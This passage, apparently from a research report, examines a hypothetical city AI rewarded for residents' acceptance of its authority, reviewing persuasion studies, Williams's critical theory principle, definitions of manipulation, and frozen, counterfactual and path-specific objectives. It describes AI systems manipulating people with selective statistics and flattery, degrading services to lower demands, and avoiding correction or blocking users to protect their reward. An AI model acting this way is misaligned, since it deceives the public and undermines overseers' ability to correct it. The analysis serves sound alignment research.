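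Residents would know that the AI works for the city, but the evidence is mixed on whether this would lead them to discount what it tells them. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

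By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion on British policy questions. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that stated the chatbot's aim and reproduced its instructions word for word. The two results may be compatible, because knowing whom a chatbot works for is less specific than knowing which opinion it is meant to promote. The city's residents would normally know only whom it works for.

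### From policies to a right to rule

None of these experiments measured belief in an authority's right to decide, and there are reasons to expect that belief to be harder to change than an opinion on a policy. The measured effects on policy opinions are probably larger than is typical, because the debaters picked proposals they expected to argue well and the disclosure experiment used questions on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive.

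If the AI persuades mainly by supplying many factual claims, it should be better at changing what residents believe the city has done than at changing what they require of the city. It can cite dozens of facts about a housing policy but fewer about whether a city may let a machine refuse someone's benefits, and a resident who objects in principle may find none of those relevant.

Opinions that people have held for longer seem to move less. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation moved American voters by nearly four points out of 100 on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, about whom most of them presumably already knew a lot. That is much less than the 12.9 points for British policies, though the countries, models and conversations all differed. It is still more than campaigns usually achieve. Chen, Kalla and Le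 (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

An experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2025) comes closest to testing the difference between liking a policy and recognising someone's standing in politics. AI messages shifted participants' views on policy and their support for candidates, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity, which concerns how people treat their political opponents. Messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. If this holds for the city, its AI would gain little from studying each resident, but it could also persuade them without personal data, so withholding that data might not be an effective safeguard.

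AI may weaken beliefs more easily than it strengthens them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to make people either more or less confident in views they already held. The AI reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but did not increase it. Buckley and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between bad and good news about Putin's popularity. An AI that obeys whichever body residents prefer could exploit this asymmetry by casting doubt on the ministry instead of praising the council.

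A yes-or-no survey also rewards weakening objections, provided that enough objectors change their answer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards, compared with between 24% and 34% when they talked to humans. If residents who reject the city's right to decide hold that view no more firmly than those participants held theirs, the AI would not need to change any deep convictions.

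The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and many residents have probably never thought about who has the right to decide welfare claims. Acceptance can also change a lot in a short time. In Uganda, the share of people who accepted the tax authorities' right to tax fell by 23 percentage points in two years. According to Abiri, recognition depends on whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable. Well-written letters can make a decision look reasoned even when the stated reasons played no part in it, and can make an office look answerable by describing an appeals process that rarely changes anything.

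But persuasion may damage the belief it is meant to support. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain how they judge political outreach that uses AI, instead of measuring whether it changes their minds. They report that people judged outreach more negatively when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI to do so. A resident might therefore find the city's letter convincing and still think less of the city for using AI to send it. An experiment that measured only agreement with the letter would miss that loss, but it would show up in the city's own survey and count against the AI.

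## Earned acceptance and manipulated acceptance

Honest explanation and good conduct also change what people believe, so a designer who wants to keep manipulation out of a legitimacy score has to decide which kinds of influence on acceptance are objectionable.

Suppose the city's AI decides 10,000 claims a year. Since last year its error rate has fallen from 6% to 4%, but for the 1,000 claims from disabled applicants it has risen from 8% to 12%. The AI could raise acceptance by five points in any of four ways:

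- It could send every resident full statistics, with both error rates and instructions for checking them.
- It could send selected statistics, which report only the fall from 6% to 4%.
- It could use flattery, telling residents who want human review of refusals that people as fair-minded as they are know a modern city can manage without it.
- It could repair the errors that affect disabled applicants, purely because residents' approval raises its score.

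All four earn the same reward. Most people would probably object only to the selected statistics and the flattery.

### The critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle for discounting some kinds of acceptance. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a state which claims authority over people, instead of merely overpowering them, owes each of them a justification. The Spartans made no such claim over the Helots, whom they enslaved and openly regarded as enemies. The critical theory principle applies when people have received a justification and accept it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

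1. Power does not justify its own use.
2. People's acceptance of a justification supports an authority only if it adds something to the authority's power.
3. Acceptance that this same power has produced is just another of its effects, and adds nothing.

Such acceptance therefore does not count in the authority's favour.

Williams's *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique* (2002) gives an earlier version of the principle with more specific conditions. One group has more power than another, and a story is supposed to justify this. The powerful at least profess the story, the disadvantaged generally accept it, and the basic cause of their acceptance is the power of the others. The powerful may also believe the story, so it would make no difference if the city's councillors sincerely believed the AI's letters. Williams contrasts this with a religious hierarchy whose members all share a false picture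 of the world and may be mistaken without anyone suffering an injustice.

Williams tests a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He describes their reasoning in four steps, which the city's residents could follow. First, they believe that the city has the right to decide claims. They then notice that they believe this only because the AI, writing for the city, told them so. Next, they see that the AI can speak with authority about the city's right only if the city has that right. Finally, they realise that the AI would have written the same letters even if the city had no such right. In Williams's own examples, which involve priests or elders, this last step requires some idea of why such people believe in their own authority. The city's residents need only know that the AI's reward depends on acceptance.

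Williams took the idea from critical theory, a tradition associated with the Frankfurt School of social thinkers, and drew on Raymond Geuss's study of it, *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, summarise Geuss's three ways of criticising an ideology. A critic can object to how people form and spread its beliefs, to the injustice it supports, or to its origins. Origins are central to Williams's principle, and Geuss had already explained why they matter. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he points out that critics fault a belief because its origin makes it likely to be false, not because of the origin itself. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) adds that, on Geuss's account, this kind of criticism is more than moralising because it treats the belief as a delusion.

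### Power over what people want

The flattery changes what residents require of the city more than what they believe about it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that people can exercise power by shaping what others want, so that no grievance arises, as well as by winning open conflicts or keeping issues off the agenda. On this view, a resident who no longer wants human review may be more completely under the city's power than one who demands it and loses.

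In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes a similar change that can happen without anyone persuading the person. The title comes from a fable in which a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has shifted, without the person noticing, to fit what they can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less and from learning through experience. An adaptive preference tends to change back when the missing option returns. If the city began to offer human review and residents immediately wanted it again, their earlier indifference would probably have been adaptive.

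An AI could exploit this process without writing any letters, by making human review slow and hard to obtain. Some residents would then stop wanting review, and acceptance might rise because the service had become worse. Screening the AI's messages would not detect this.

A well-known difficulty with Lukes's account is that a critic needs some idea of what a person's interests are to show that someone else has shaped that person's wants against those interests. Williams's test requires less of the critic, since residents themselves judge how they came to want what they want.

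### Objections to the principle

Power shapes much of what people learn. Children go to school because the law requires it, and Williams grants that even a good teacher only replaces compulsion with other powers of persuasion. If every belief shaped by power failed his test, arithmetic would fail it too. Williams replies that teachers have no obvious reason to teach arithmetic unless it is true, and that lessons show pupils other ways of finding out. The full statistics share this second advantage, because residents can check the figures for themselves.

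The causes of a belief are also hard to establish. Williams says the difficulty with the principle is deciding what counts as "produced by" power. A belief may benefit the powerful without their having caused it. The city could estimate the effect of its letters by sending them to a random half of residents. If acceptance was 70% among them and 62% among the rest, the letters would have raised it by about 8 points. But the city would not know which residents had changed their minds because of the letters, and a letter with full statistics might raise acceptance as much as a flattering one.

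Some beliefs produced by power are true. The city may have the right to decide claims even if residents believe so only because of the AI's letters. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The principle can avoid this fallacy because it concerns what acceptance is evidence for. A job applicant who forges a reference may still be good at the job, but the reference is no evidence of it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, describes the error in manipulated acceptance as circular reasoning, in which people rely on an authority's word that the authority is reliable. Williams further concludes that an arrangement accepted only for this reason is to that extent unjust. A designer can leave manipulated acceptance out of a score without agreeing with that conclusion.

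Aytac objects that the principle rules out too much. Suppose a ruler discriminates against one group, and everyone else comes to identify with the ruler as a result. The ruler's power produced their acceptance, but the ruler has not coerced them. Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only when the authority also exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it. This may be a better account of domination, but it would make a worse legitimacy score, because an AI could win over long-standing residents by treating newcomers harshly, and the residents' acceptance would count in full.

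The result of Williams's test also depends on which beliefs people use to apply it. Almost anything passes if they rely on all their present beliefs. If they use an outsider's beliefs, the result is just the outsider's opinion, and Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics can know that ideology has not distorted their own judgement too. Williams starts from people's present beliefs and imagines them gradually revising these through criticism. But once an AI has lowered residents' standards, they may see nothing wrong with the letters that lowered them. Engineers could apply a version of the principle by scoring the AI according to the beliefs residents held before it acted, or would have held without it.

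### Definitions of manipulation

AI researchers have tried to define objectionable influence more directly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines definitions based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

All four things on the list raise the city AI's reward, so it has an incentive to do each of them, and we can't tell them apart by incentive. A system can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so, for example because it learned to imitate manipulative text from the internet.

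A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition excludes accidents, such as a slanted letter an AI sends while trying out wordings at random. But an AI that plans ahead intends to raise acceptance in all four cases, including the repair.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. It is hard to say what people have to know to count as aware of the influence.

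*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. If residents do not know that the city rewards its AI for acceptance, the objective is hidden in all four cases. If they learned this from the city, the objective would no longer be hidden, even if the AI's letters stayed the same.

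Suppose instead that residents have to know the AI's method. The selected statistics and the flattery are then covert, because both work best when residents do not notice them. The full statistics and the repair are open. This classification matches most people's likely reactions, but the test would not always do so. If the AI tested 40 versions of the full statistics and sent the clearest, residents would not know about that method. Flattery can also work on people who recognise it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires.

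Many philosophers have defined manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Flattery fits this definition, because a compliment is no reason to give up human review. The selected statistics are harder to classify, since residents may reason well from the figure they receive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone tries to stop another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The definition may also cover too much. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can influence people without telling them anything new, but they are not obviously manipulative.

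Harm separates the cases better, but judging it is harder. By one definition the paper reviews, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. The selected statistics probably harm disabled applicants by hiding a problem that other residents might have pressed the city to fix. Whether the flattery harms residents depends on whether they need human review. If the review is useless, the flattery does no harm in this sense, although it still bypasses their judgement. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid these questions, but then an AI tutor that chooses exercises to teach students mathematics would also count as manipulative.

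The table applies these definitions and Williams's test to the four cases, on the assumption that the AI planned each action and that residents do not know how the city rewards the AI.

| Basis for objecting | Full statistics | Selected statistics | Flattery | Repair for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
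| Hidden method | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bypassing reason | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Harm | No | Probably | Depends on the value of review | No |
| Williams's test | No | Probably | Probably | No |

Under Williams's test, residents would probably reconsider if they learned that the AI had left out the worse results for disabled applicants. If they learned instead that it had repaired errors only to win their approval, the repairs would still give them a reason to accept the city. The AI's motive does not make that acceptance less earned, but it is a reason to worry about what the AI will do when it runs out of repairs that residents notice.

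### Judging how people reach their beliefs

Williams's test evaluates the process that produced a belief. Two proposals from AI alignment research do the same, though neither is about political authority.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has proposed legitimate deliberation as a target for AI systems. "Legitimate" here describes good reasoning, though Demski chose the word partly for its association with legitimate government. He distinguishes legitimacy from endorsement, which depends on whose judgement a person actually adopts. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a benefit claim if, on learning that he puts the chance of an error between 60% and 70%, she would put it in that range too. An AI that maximised endorsement would probably find cases in which people trust what they should not. Legitimacy is the ideal, and endorsement is only a proxy for it, much as acceptance is only a proxy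 for a right to rule.

Demski considers an AI that acts now on the feedback it expects to receive later. Such an AI would be easy to correct in one respect, because it would shut down today if it expected people to conclude tomorrow that it should have. But if it treated all feedback as valid, it could manipulate people into approving of the manipulation and take their approval as proof that it had acted well. Demski would therefore train it to discount feedback that came from an illegitimate process. In the city, the AI would predict that flattered residents will say yes, but it would give that answer no weight.

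This only works if the AI can recognise illegitimate influence. Demski expects the concept to be too complex to define simply, so AI systems would have to learn it in collaboration with people. A system that ruled out many forms of manipulation but missed a few could still fail catastrophically. Demski hopes that an approximately legitimate process would correct its own errors, but has not shown that it would.

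Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is about changes in what people value. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects the music has something worth appreciating and goes to concerts until he appreciates it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference must be in how they acquired it. Ammann's provisional criterion is how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or reverse it. A third person, who comes to love jazz through a recommender system, falls in between.

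The flattery does badly by this criterion because residents did not set out to reconsider human review, and people who do not notice a change cannot easily stop it. The case would be different if a resident asked the AI for the best arguments on both sides and was persuaded by them. The city could give residents some of this control by letting them decline persuasive letters or see what the AI had sent to others.

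Ammann argues that AI systems should also not prevent legitimate changes in values. A penalty on any change in residents' standards would violate this requirement. The designer therefore has to decide which changes to allow, in addition to detecting them.

### The judgement a designer cannot avoid

Under Weber's sociological definition, legitimacy depends on people's attitudes, regardless of what produced them. A score based only on that definition would therefore count manipulated acceptance as legitimacy. To exclude it, the designer needs a separate rule about which causes of acceptance count.

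Suppose 70 of 100 residents accept the city's right to decide. Also suppose the city knows that 40 of them do so because of its conduct, 10 because they saw full statistics, 12 because they saw only selected statistics, and 8 because they were flattered. The purely descriptive score, which counts everyone who accepts the city's right to decide, is 70%. Excluding the flattered residents lowers it to 62%, and also excluding those who saw only selected statistics lowers it to 50%. Even with perfect knowledge of the causes, the city has to decide which ways of forming beliefs are proper in order to choose among these scores.

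The city could try to leave this choice to residents by asking which kinds of persuasion they approve of. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that a social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month. But the AI could influence residents' answers too. Deferring to those answers is also a normative choice, and the researchers note that it may be wrong to respect some of the wishes people express.

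A defender of acceptance can reply that this judgement assumes much less than a full theory of rightful rule. Williams says that his method relies on a theory of error, not a theory of moral truth. It requires only that certain sources lack the authority they claim. Followers of Locke, Raz and Rousseau disagree about what gives the city its right to decide, but they could all agree that hiding an error rate does nothing to establish that right. Aytac quotes the political theorist Enzo Rossi's view that the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable justifications is "not moral but epistemic".

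The reply is strong when the AI misleads people with selected statistics, because they can recognise a misleading omission without agreeing on what makes an authority legitimate. It is weaker when the AI changes people's standards. A resident who learns how the AI flattered them may still think that human review is unnecessary, and others may disagree about whether that is a considered opinion or a result of the flattery. Even a thin rule must also allow for ordinary politics. Aytac points out that group loyalties and lack of time always distort political judgement, so a score that excluded every badly formed belief might leave little acceptance to count. A more workable rule would exclude only beliefs that the authority or its AI had distorted.

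Judging only whether acceptance was manipulated also leaves open whether an authority has a right to rule. People can honestly defend an authority that lacks this right, and an AI that lacks it could persuade people to accept its authority without manipulating anyone. A designer who excludes only manipulated acceptance would have to count theirs.

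## Objectives that use frozen or counterfactual beliefs

The city's AI has a reason to change residents' beliefs because its score depends on what they believe after it acts. Several proposals would score an agent by other beliefs. A frozen-belief objective uses the beliefs or standards people held before the agent acted. A counterfactual-belief objective uses the ones they would have held if the agent had followed a baseline policy (some harmless default behaviour). Before using either, the city has to decide which beliefs in the score to replace.

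### What the city should freeze

Suppose the city finds in January that 70% of residents accept its right to decide, and uses that figure as the AI's score for the whole year. Because the score stays at 70% whatever the AI does, it gains nothing by flattering anyone, but it also gains nothing by repairing errors. The published proposals do not discuss this problem, which does not arise in the settings they cover. For example, a recommender's designers can freeze a user's tastes and still use them to judge new posts. But acceptance is itself a judgement, so the city cannot use the frozen figure to evaluate what the AI does later.

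The city can avoid this by freezing only residents' standards. The simple model of acceptance, S ⊆ B, compares a resident's standards S with the resident's beliefs B. The city can replace S with S₀, the standards the resident reported in January, and B with V, the facts that auditors have verified about the city's conduct. The AI's score is then the share of residents for whom S₀ ⊆ V.

In the earlier example, all 100 residents require equal rules. Sixty of them also require an official who can overturn the AI's refusals, and 30 of those wrongly believe that one exists. Acceptance is 70%, but the new score is 40%, because the auditors find that the rules are equal but that no such official exists. The AI cannot raise this score by convincing the other 30 that there is an official, or by persuading them to stop requiring one. If the city appoints such an official, the score rises to 100%.

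The city has to make both replacements. The table scores the AI's three options discussed earlier: repairing errors, running a campaign that lowers standards, and falsely announcing that an official reviews every refusal. Doing nothing scores 0.50 in every row, assuming residents are right about the city's conduct unless the AI misleads them.

| What the score uses | Repair | Campaign | False announcement |
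|---|---|---|---|
| Current acceptance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Frozen acceptance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frozen standards, current information | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Frozen standards, verified conduct | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Repair is the AI's best option only in the last row.

The same change affects how the AI divides its effort. With x units spent on repair and y on messages, it gained 6√x + 8√y points of acceptance, and its best split put only 3.6 of its ten units into repair. If messages no longer count, it gains 6√x, which is largest when all ten units go to repair. The score then rises by 19.0 points instead of 31.6, but the city gets nearly three times as much repair work. This holds however persuasive the messages are, as long as they do not also persuade the auditors. If the auditors relied partly on what residents told them, so that messages kept a tenth of their effect, the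 AI would gain 6√x + 0.8√y, and its best split would put about 0.17 units into messages.

This approach has other drawbacks for the city. It has to ask residents what they require, which is a harder question than whether they accept, and it has to fund the audits. Honest explanation is also no longer rewarded, even a letter with full statistics, unless residents include a clear explanation among their requirements. Auditors could at least check for one.

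### Frozen preference models and current reward functions

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues freeze a user's preferences in the objective by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user. If the recommender makes the user angrier, the user may click more often, but the model still predicts the clicks of the calmer person, so the reward does not increase. The recommender must still find posts that the original user would like.

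The model's training data should not reflect the AI's influence on people. If the model learns from long sessions, its prediction for the tenth post will include the first nine posts' effect on the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Similarly, the city would need to record residents' standards before the AI had written to anyone. If it used surveys from the AI's first year, the score would include the effect of that year's letters.

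A permanently frozen model cannot follow people who change their minds. Current-reward-function optimisation freezes the reward function only while the agent is planning. Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At each step k, the agent goes through four stages:

1. It reads the reward function now in force, Θₖ.
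2. It simulates what would happen under each plan open to it.
3. It scores every simulated state with Θₖ, even if the plan would have changed the reward function by then.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever function is in force at the next step.

An ordinary agent maximises Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ), which scores the state at each time t with the reward function in use at that time. An agent with a frozen objective maximises Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every state with the function in use at time k, so it cannot raise its total by later switching to a function that gives higher scores.

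The agent may, however, undo its own work if its reward function changes. In the game with rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area for several moves, then push them out again because the user has corrected the function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the agent. One takes into account that its later self will follow a different function. Since the game starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks, this version avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The other version plans as if its present function would govern everything it does later, so it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

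Suppose that the city's residents do not yet require human review, but newspapers are campaigning for it. An AI that anticipates the change in its own aim expects to spend effort later on human review, which has no value by residents' present standards. It therefore has a reason to write against the newspapers' campaign. An AI that ignores the coming change keeps repairing errors and turns to human review once residents ask for it, but it does nothing to protect their standards from accidents or from other people's manipulation. The second AI still seems better for a public authority, because residents should be free to change what they require. However, its guarantee against tampering depends on the privacy assumption, which is doubtful in the city.

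### When the frozen view is the wrong one

Freezing people's beliefs preserves any that have already been manipulated. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until an AI makes him a believer. If the designers record his preferences after that, the AI scores best by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he recovered, it would convert him again, even though he would then object. An AI that used his current preferences at each step would not convert him again after he recovered, but it would do nothing to help him recover.

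Suppose 60 residents required an official, but a campaign persuaded 20 of them to drop that requirement before the city recorded residents' standards. With equal rules and no official, the score would be 60% instead of 40%. Appointing an official would then add 40 points instead of 60, so the campaign would have permanently weakened the AI's reason to press for one.

Lock-in can do harm even when nobody manipulated the original view. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, though Charlie would have come to question them. A public can outgrow its standards too. Industrial countries came to expect governments to protect workers, and an AI frozen on an earlier generation's standards would have given that expectation no weight.

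The AI may work to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe an example in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. The human player at first cares only about delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions after carrying one to a pot. A robot partner that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player's way to the pot, because a player who likes onions will deliver fewer dishes. Likewise, residents who come to want human review can vote for a council that spends money on it instead of on whatever the January standards favoured. An AI scored by the January standards would gain by keeping residents from wanting human review.

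A frozen objective can also lead people to reject the view it is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would need encouragement to try, and he would hate it once he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, while he rates his life at −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues show that the gap between the frozen score and people's current experience can be arbitrarily large. An AI that followed his current preferences would also push him into poetry, but would stop encouraging him once he disliked it.

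Similarly, residents who require human review in January may find by June that it delays every payment by a month, and wish the city had never introduced it. The frozen score remains high. The AI has changed residents' standards by doing what they asked, without trying to change them.

Recording people's preferences again from time to time is the obvious remedy, but it has two problems. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob, once he believed conspiracy theories, would ask for more of them. Regular updates can also restore the AI's incentive to manipulate preferences. Suppose the city records standards anew each January. If the AI spends the first year on a campaign to lower them, it makes no repairs and scores 0.50 that year. The lower standards count from the next January, and it then scores 0.70 a year. Repair would earn 0.60 every year. The campaign therefore scores 0.10 less than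 repair in the first year and 0.10 more in each later year, so its total is higher over three years or more.

An AI that planned using only its current standards would not reason this way. But keeping the best-scoring of several AIs each year could still favour one that ran the campaign, as with Krueger and colleagues' recommenders.

Carroll and colleagues built their examples to prove that these failures are possible, so the examples do not show how common the failures are. Freezing a manipulated view seems the easiest failure for the city to avoid, since the city can record standards before it switches the AI on. The poet's problem is harder, because even a perfect record of what residents want may not show what they will want once they have it.

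### Two parallel worlds

Frozen standards exclude every later change, whereas the city only wants to exclude the changes its AI causes. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward. The designers could instead tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes does not reveal what would otherwise have been there.

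A counterfactual reward function makes this precise. The designers choose a baseline policy, π_safe, that should have little influence on people. The agent predicts a parallel world in which it follows π_safe, including how people there would update the reward function. It then acts in the real world but scores the results with the parallel world's function. If Θ̃ₜ is that function at time t, the agent maximises

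Σ R(sₜ; Θ̃ₜ),

where the states sₜ are real and the functions Θ̃ₜ are hypothetical. In the game with rocks and diamonds, π_safe might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user behaves, it can predict that the user would have corrected the function, so it gathers diamonds without needing the correction.

The city could use the standards that residents would have had if the AI had sent only a plain notice of each decision. Suppose 60 of the 100 residents required an official in January. With plain notices, a newspaper series about wrongful refusals elsewhere would have raised this number to 75. In reality, the AI's letters have reduced it to 50. The table gives the score for verified conduct under each set of standards.

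| Standards used | Score with no official | Score with an official | Gain from appointing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Frozen in January | 40% | 100% | 60 points |
| Counterfactual | 25% | 100% | 75 points |

With counterfactual standards, the newspaper series counts and the letters do not.

The agent still has a reason to learn about the parallel world, because better predictions help it score well. Everitt and colleagues regard this as mostly desirable, since the agent is trying to find out what people want, but they warn that it might interrogate users forcefully. The city's AI might leave some neighbourhoods without its letters to see what residents there come to require, as a careful researcher would, but it might also read residents' private messages.

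Counterfactual standards can make the AI ignore a justified correction. Suppose residents discover that the AI has been slanting its letters and start requiring an independent check on everything it sends. In the counterfactual world, where the AI sent only plain notices, nobody demands a check. The AI would then give the new requirement no weight, even though its own misconduct made the check necessary.

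Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that try to learn people's true goals directly and treat what people say as evidence. These agents can discount evidence they have corrupted, but only if the designers have correctly specified how evidence relates to the goals. For the city, this would mean knowing how much flattery distorts an answer. Counterfactual reward functions avoid that problem if the agent can learn how people would have behaved.

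To keep such systems correctable, Everitt and colleagues suggest that people should be able to replace the learning process, and that the agent should plan as if they never will. The agent would then have no reason to resist a replacement. The city could switch the AI to current standards if the counterfactual ones began to look wrong. But the council would control the switch and benefits from acceptance, so it might make the change when residents' current standards were low and so easier to meet.

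### Obeying the authority residents would have preferred

Counterfactual beliefs fit most naturally with the AI that obeys either the council or the national ministry, whichever more residents accept. In the earlier example, a campaign with a 2-point penalty raised its expected score from 3.7 to 6.2 by making residents more likely to prefer the council. If the AI must instead obey the body that residents would have preferred under the baseline, the campaign can't affect which body that is. The penalty then lowers the expected score from 3.7 to 1.7, so the AI does better not to campaign.

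Armstrong and colleagues tested this approach on their example of the child choosing between banking and medicine. The baseline policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever she would have said. In the case where the ordinary agent avoided asking and took the money, the counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope. When the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother before collecting the money, just to make banking its official goal. It earned 9.5, while the counterfactual agent earned 9.9 because it did not need to ask.

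In another test, each parent was equally likely to give either answer. The ordinary agent asked the father, who stood nearer, and the counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother. Judged by the mother's answer, the ordinary agent scored 2.45 on average and the counterfactual agent scored 5.0. But the mother's answer counted as correct only because the researchers had chosen a baseline that led to her.

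The city would face the same choice with higher stakes. Residents in the parallel world hear mostly from the council if the baseline AI sends the council's standard leaflets, and mostly from the ministry if it sends the ministry's. When opinion is evenly divided, whoever writes the baseline may decide which body the AI obeys. A baseline in which the AI sends both sets of leaflets, or neither, would be easier to defend.

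There is also a political objection, which is that the AI can disregard people who have honestly changed their minds. Suppose a survey finds that 55% of residents prefer the council, but the AI estimates that only 48% would have done so under the baseline, so it obeys the ministry. Some of the difference may come from slanted letters, but some may come from residents seeing how well claims went under the council's rules. The calculation removes both effects, so an AI built to follow public acceptance would act on its estimate of what residents would have preferred instead of what they prefer now.

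### Blocking one path to the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats frozen and counterfactual objectives as special cases of one method, which divides the agent's environment into a robust part and a delicate part. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. For example, designers might think it wrong to rank people's political views, or the law might forbid anyone to steer the price of an asset. An institution may also leave the matter to someone else, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences. Residents' standards are delicate for the first and third of these reasons, since it is not a benefits office's role to decide what the public should demand.

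Let Z stand for the delicate variables, a for the action the agent is considering, and ā for a default action. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the value Z would take after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The agent gets credit for its action's effect on the robust part of the world, while the delicate variables, Z, take the values they would have had under the default action. For decisions that stretch over time, the agent also assumes some policy for its own later actions. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of nested counterfactual to test for the incentive, whereas this method uses it as the objective. The causal diagram for this objective has no path from the agent's action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

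If the city treats standards and false beliefs as delicate, the AI scores 0.60 for repairing errors and 0.50 for either the campaign or the false announcement. If the city instead treats acceptance as delicate, all the options score 0.50, just as they all did when the city froze acceptance.

The designers must estimate what Z would have been, and Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to do so.

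| Baseline | What the city would use | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulated standards under a trusted policy, such as plain notices | The city can simulate public opinion well |
| State baseline | A rule for how standards usually change | The city knows the natural trend |
| Fixed state | The last standards it recorded | Standards change little in the meantime |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline, while frozen preference models and current-reward-function optimisation use a fixed state. Whichever baseline the city chooses, the estimate must not depend on the AI's action, even indirectly. If the city kept updating its trend from surveys of people who had read the AI's letters, the AI could gain by using the letters to shift the trend.

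Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. Barging itself earns nothing. An ordinary agent barges the person aside, takes the short path and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate, so the objective scores each plan as if the person were still on the path. The short path therefore counts as blocked even if the agent barges, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

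The drop from 10 to 1 is intentional, because the reward left out the harm to the person. If the designers had known to subtract 11 for barging, the ordinary agent would have scored −1 and the path-specific agent would still have scored 1. They could have written that penalty in this example, but the method is meant for cases where designers can't, such as a reward for having the right political opinions.

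The path-specific agent does not try to keep the person where they are. If they fall into the river for a reason unrelated to the agent, it takes the short path and earns 10. Likewise, if a newspaper persuades residents that human review is unnecessary, the city's AI can stop providing it after the next update. The AI has no incentive to argue with the newspaper, as it would if it were penalized for any change in residents' standards.

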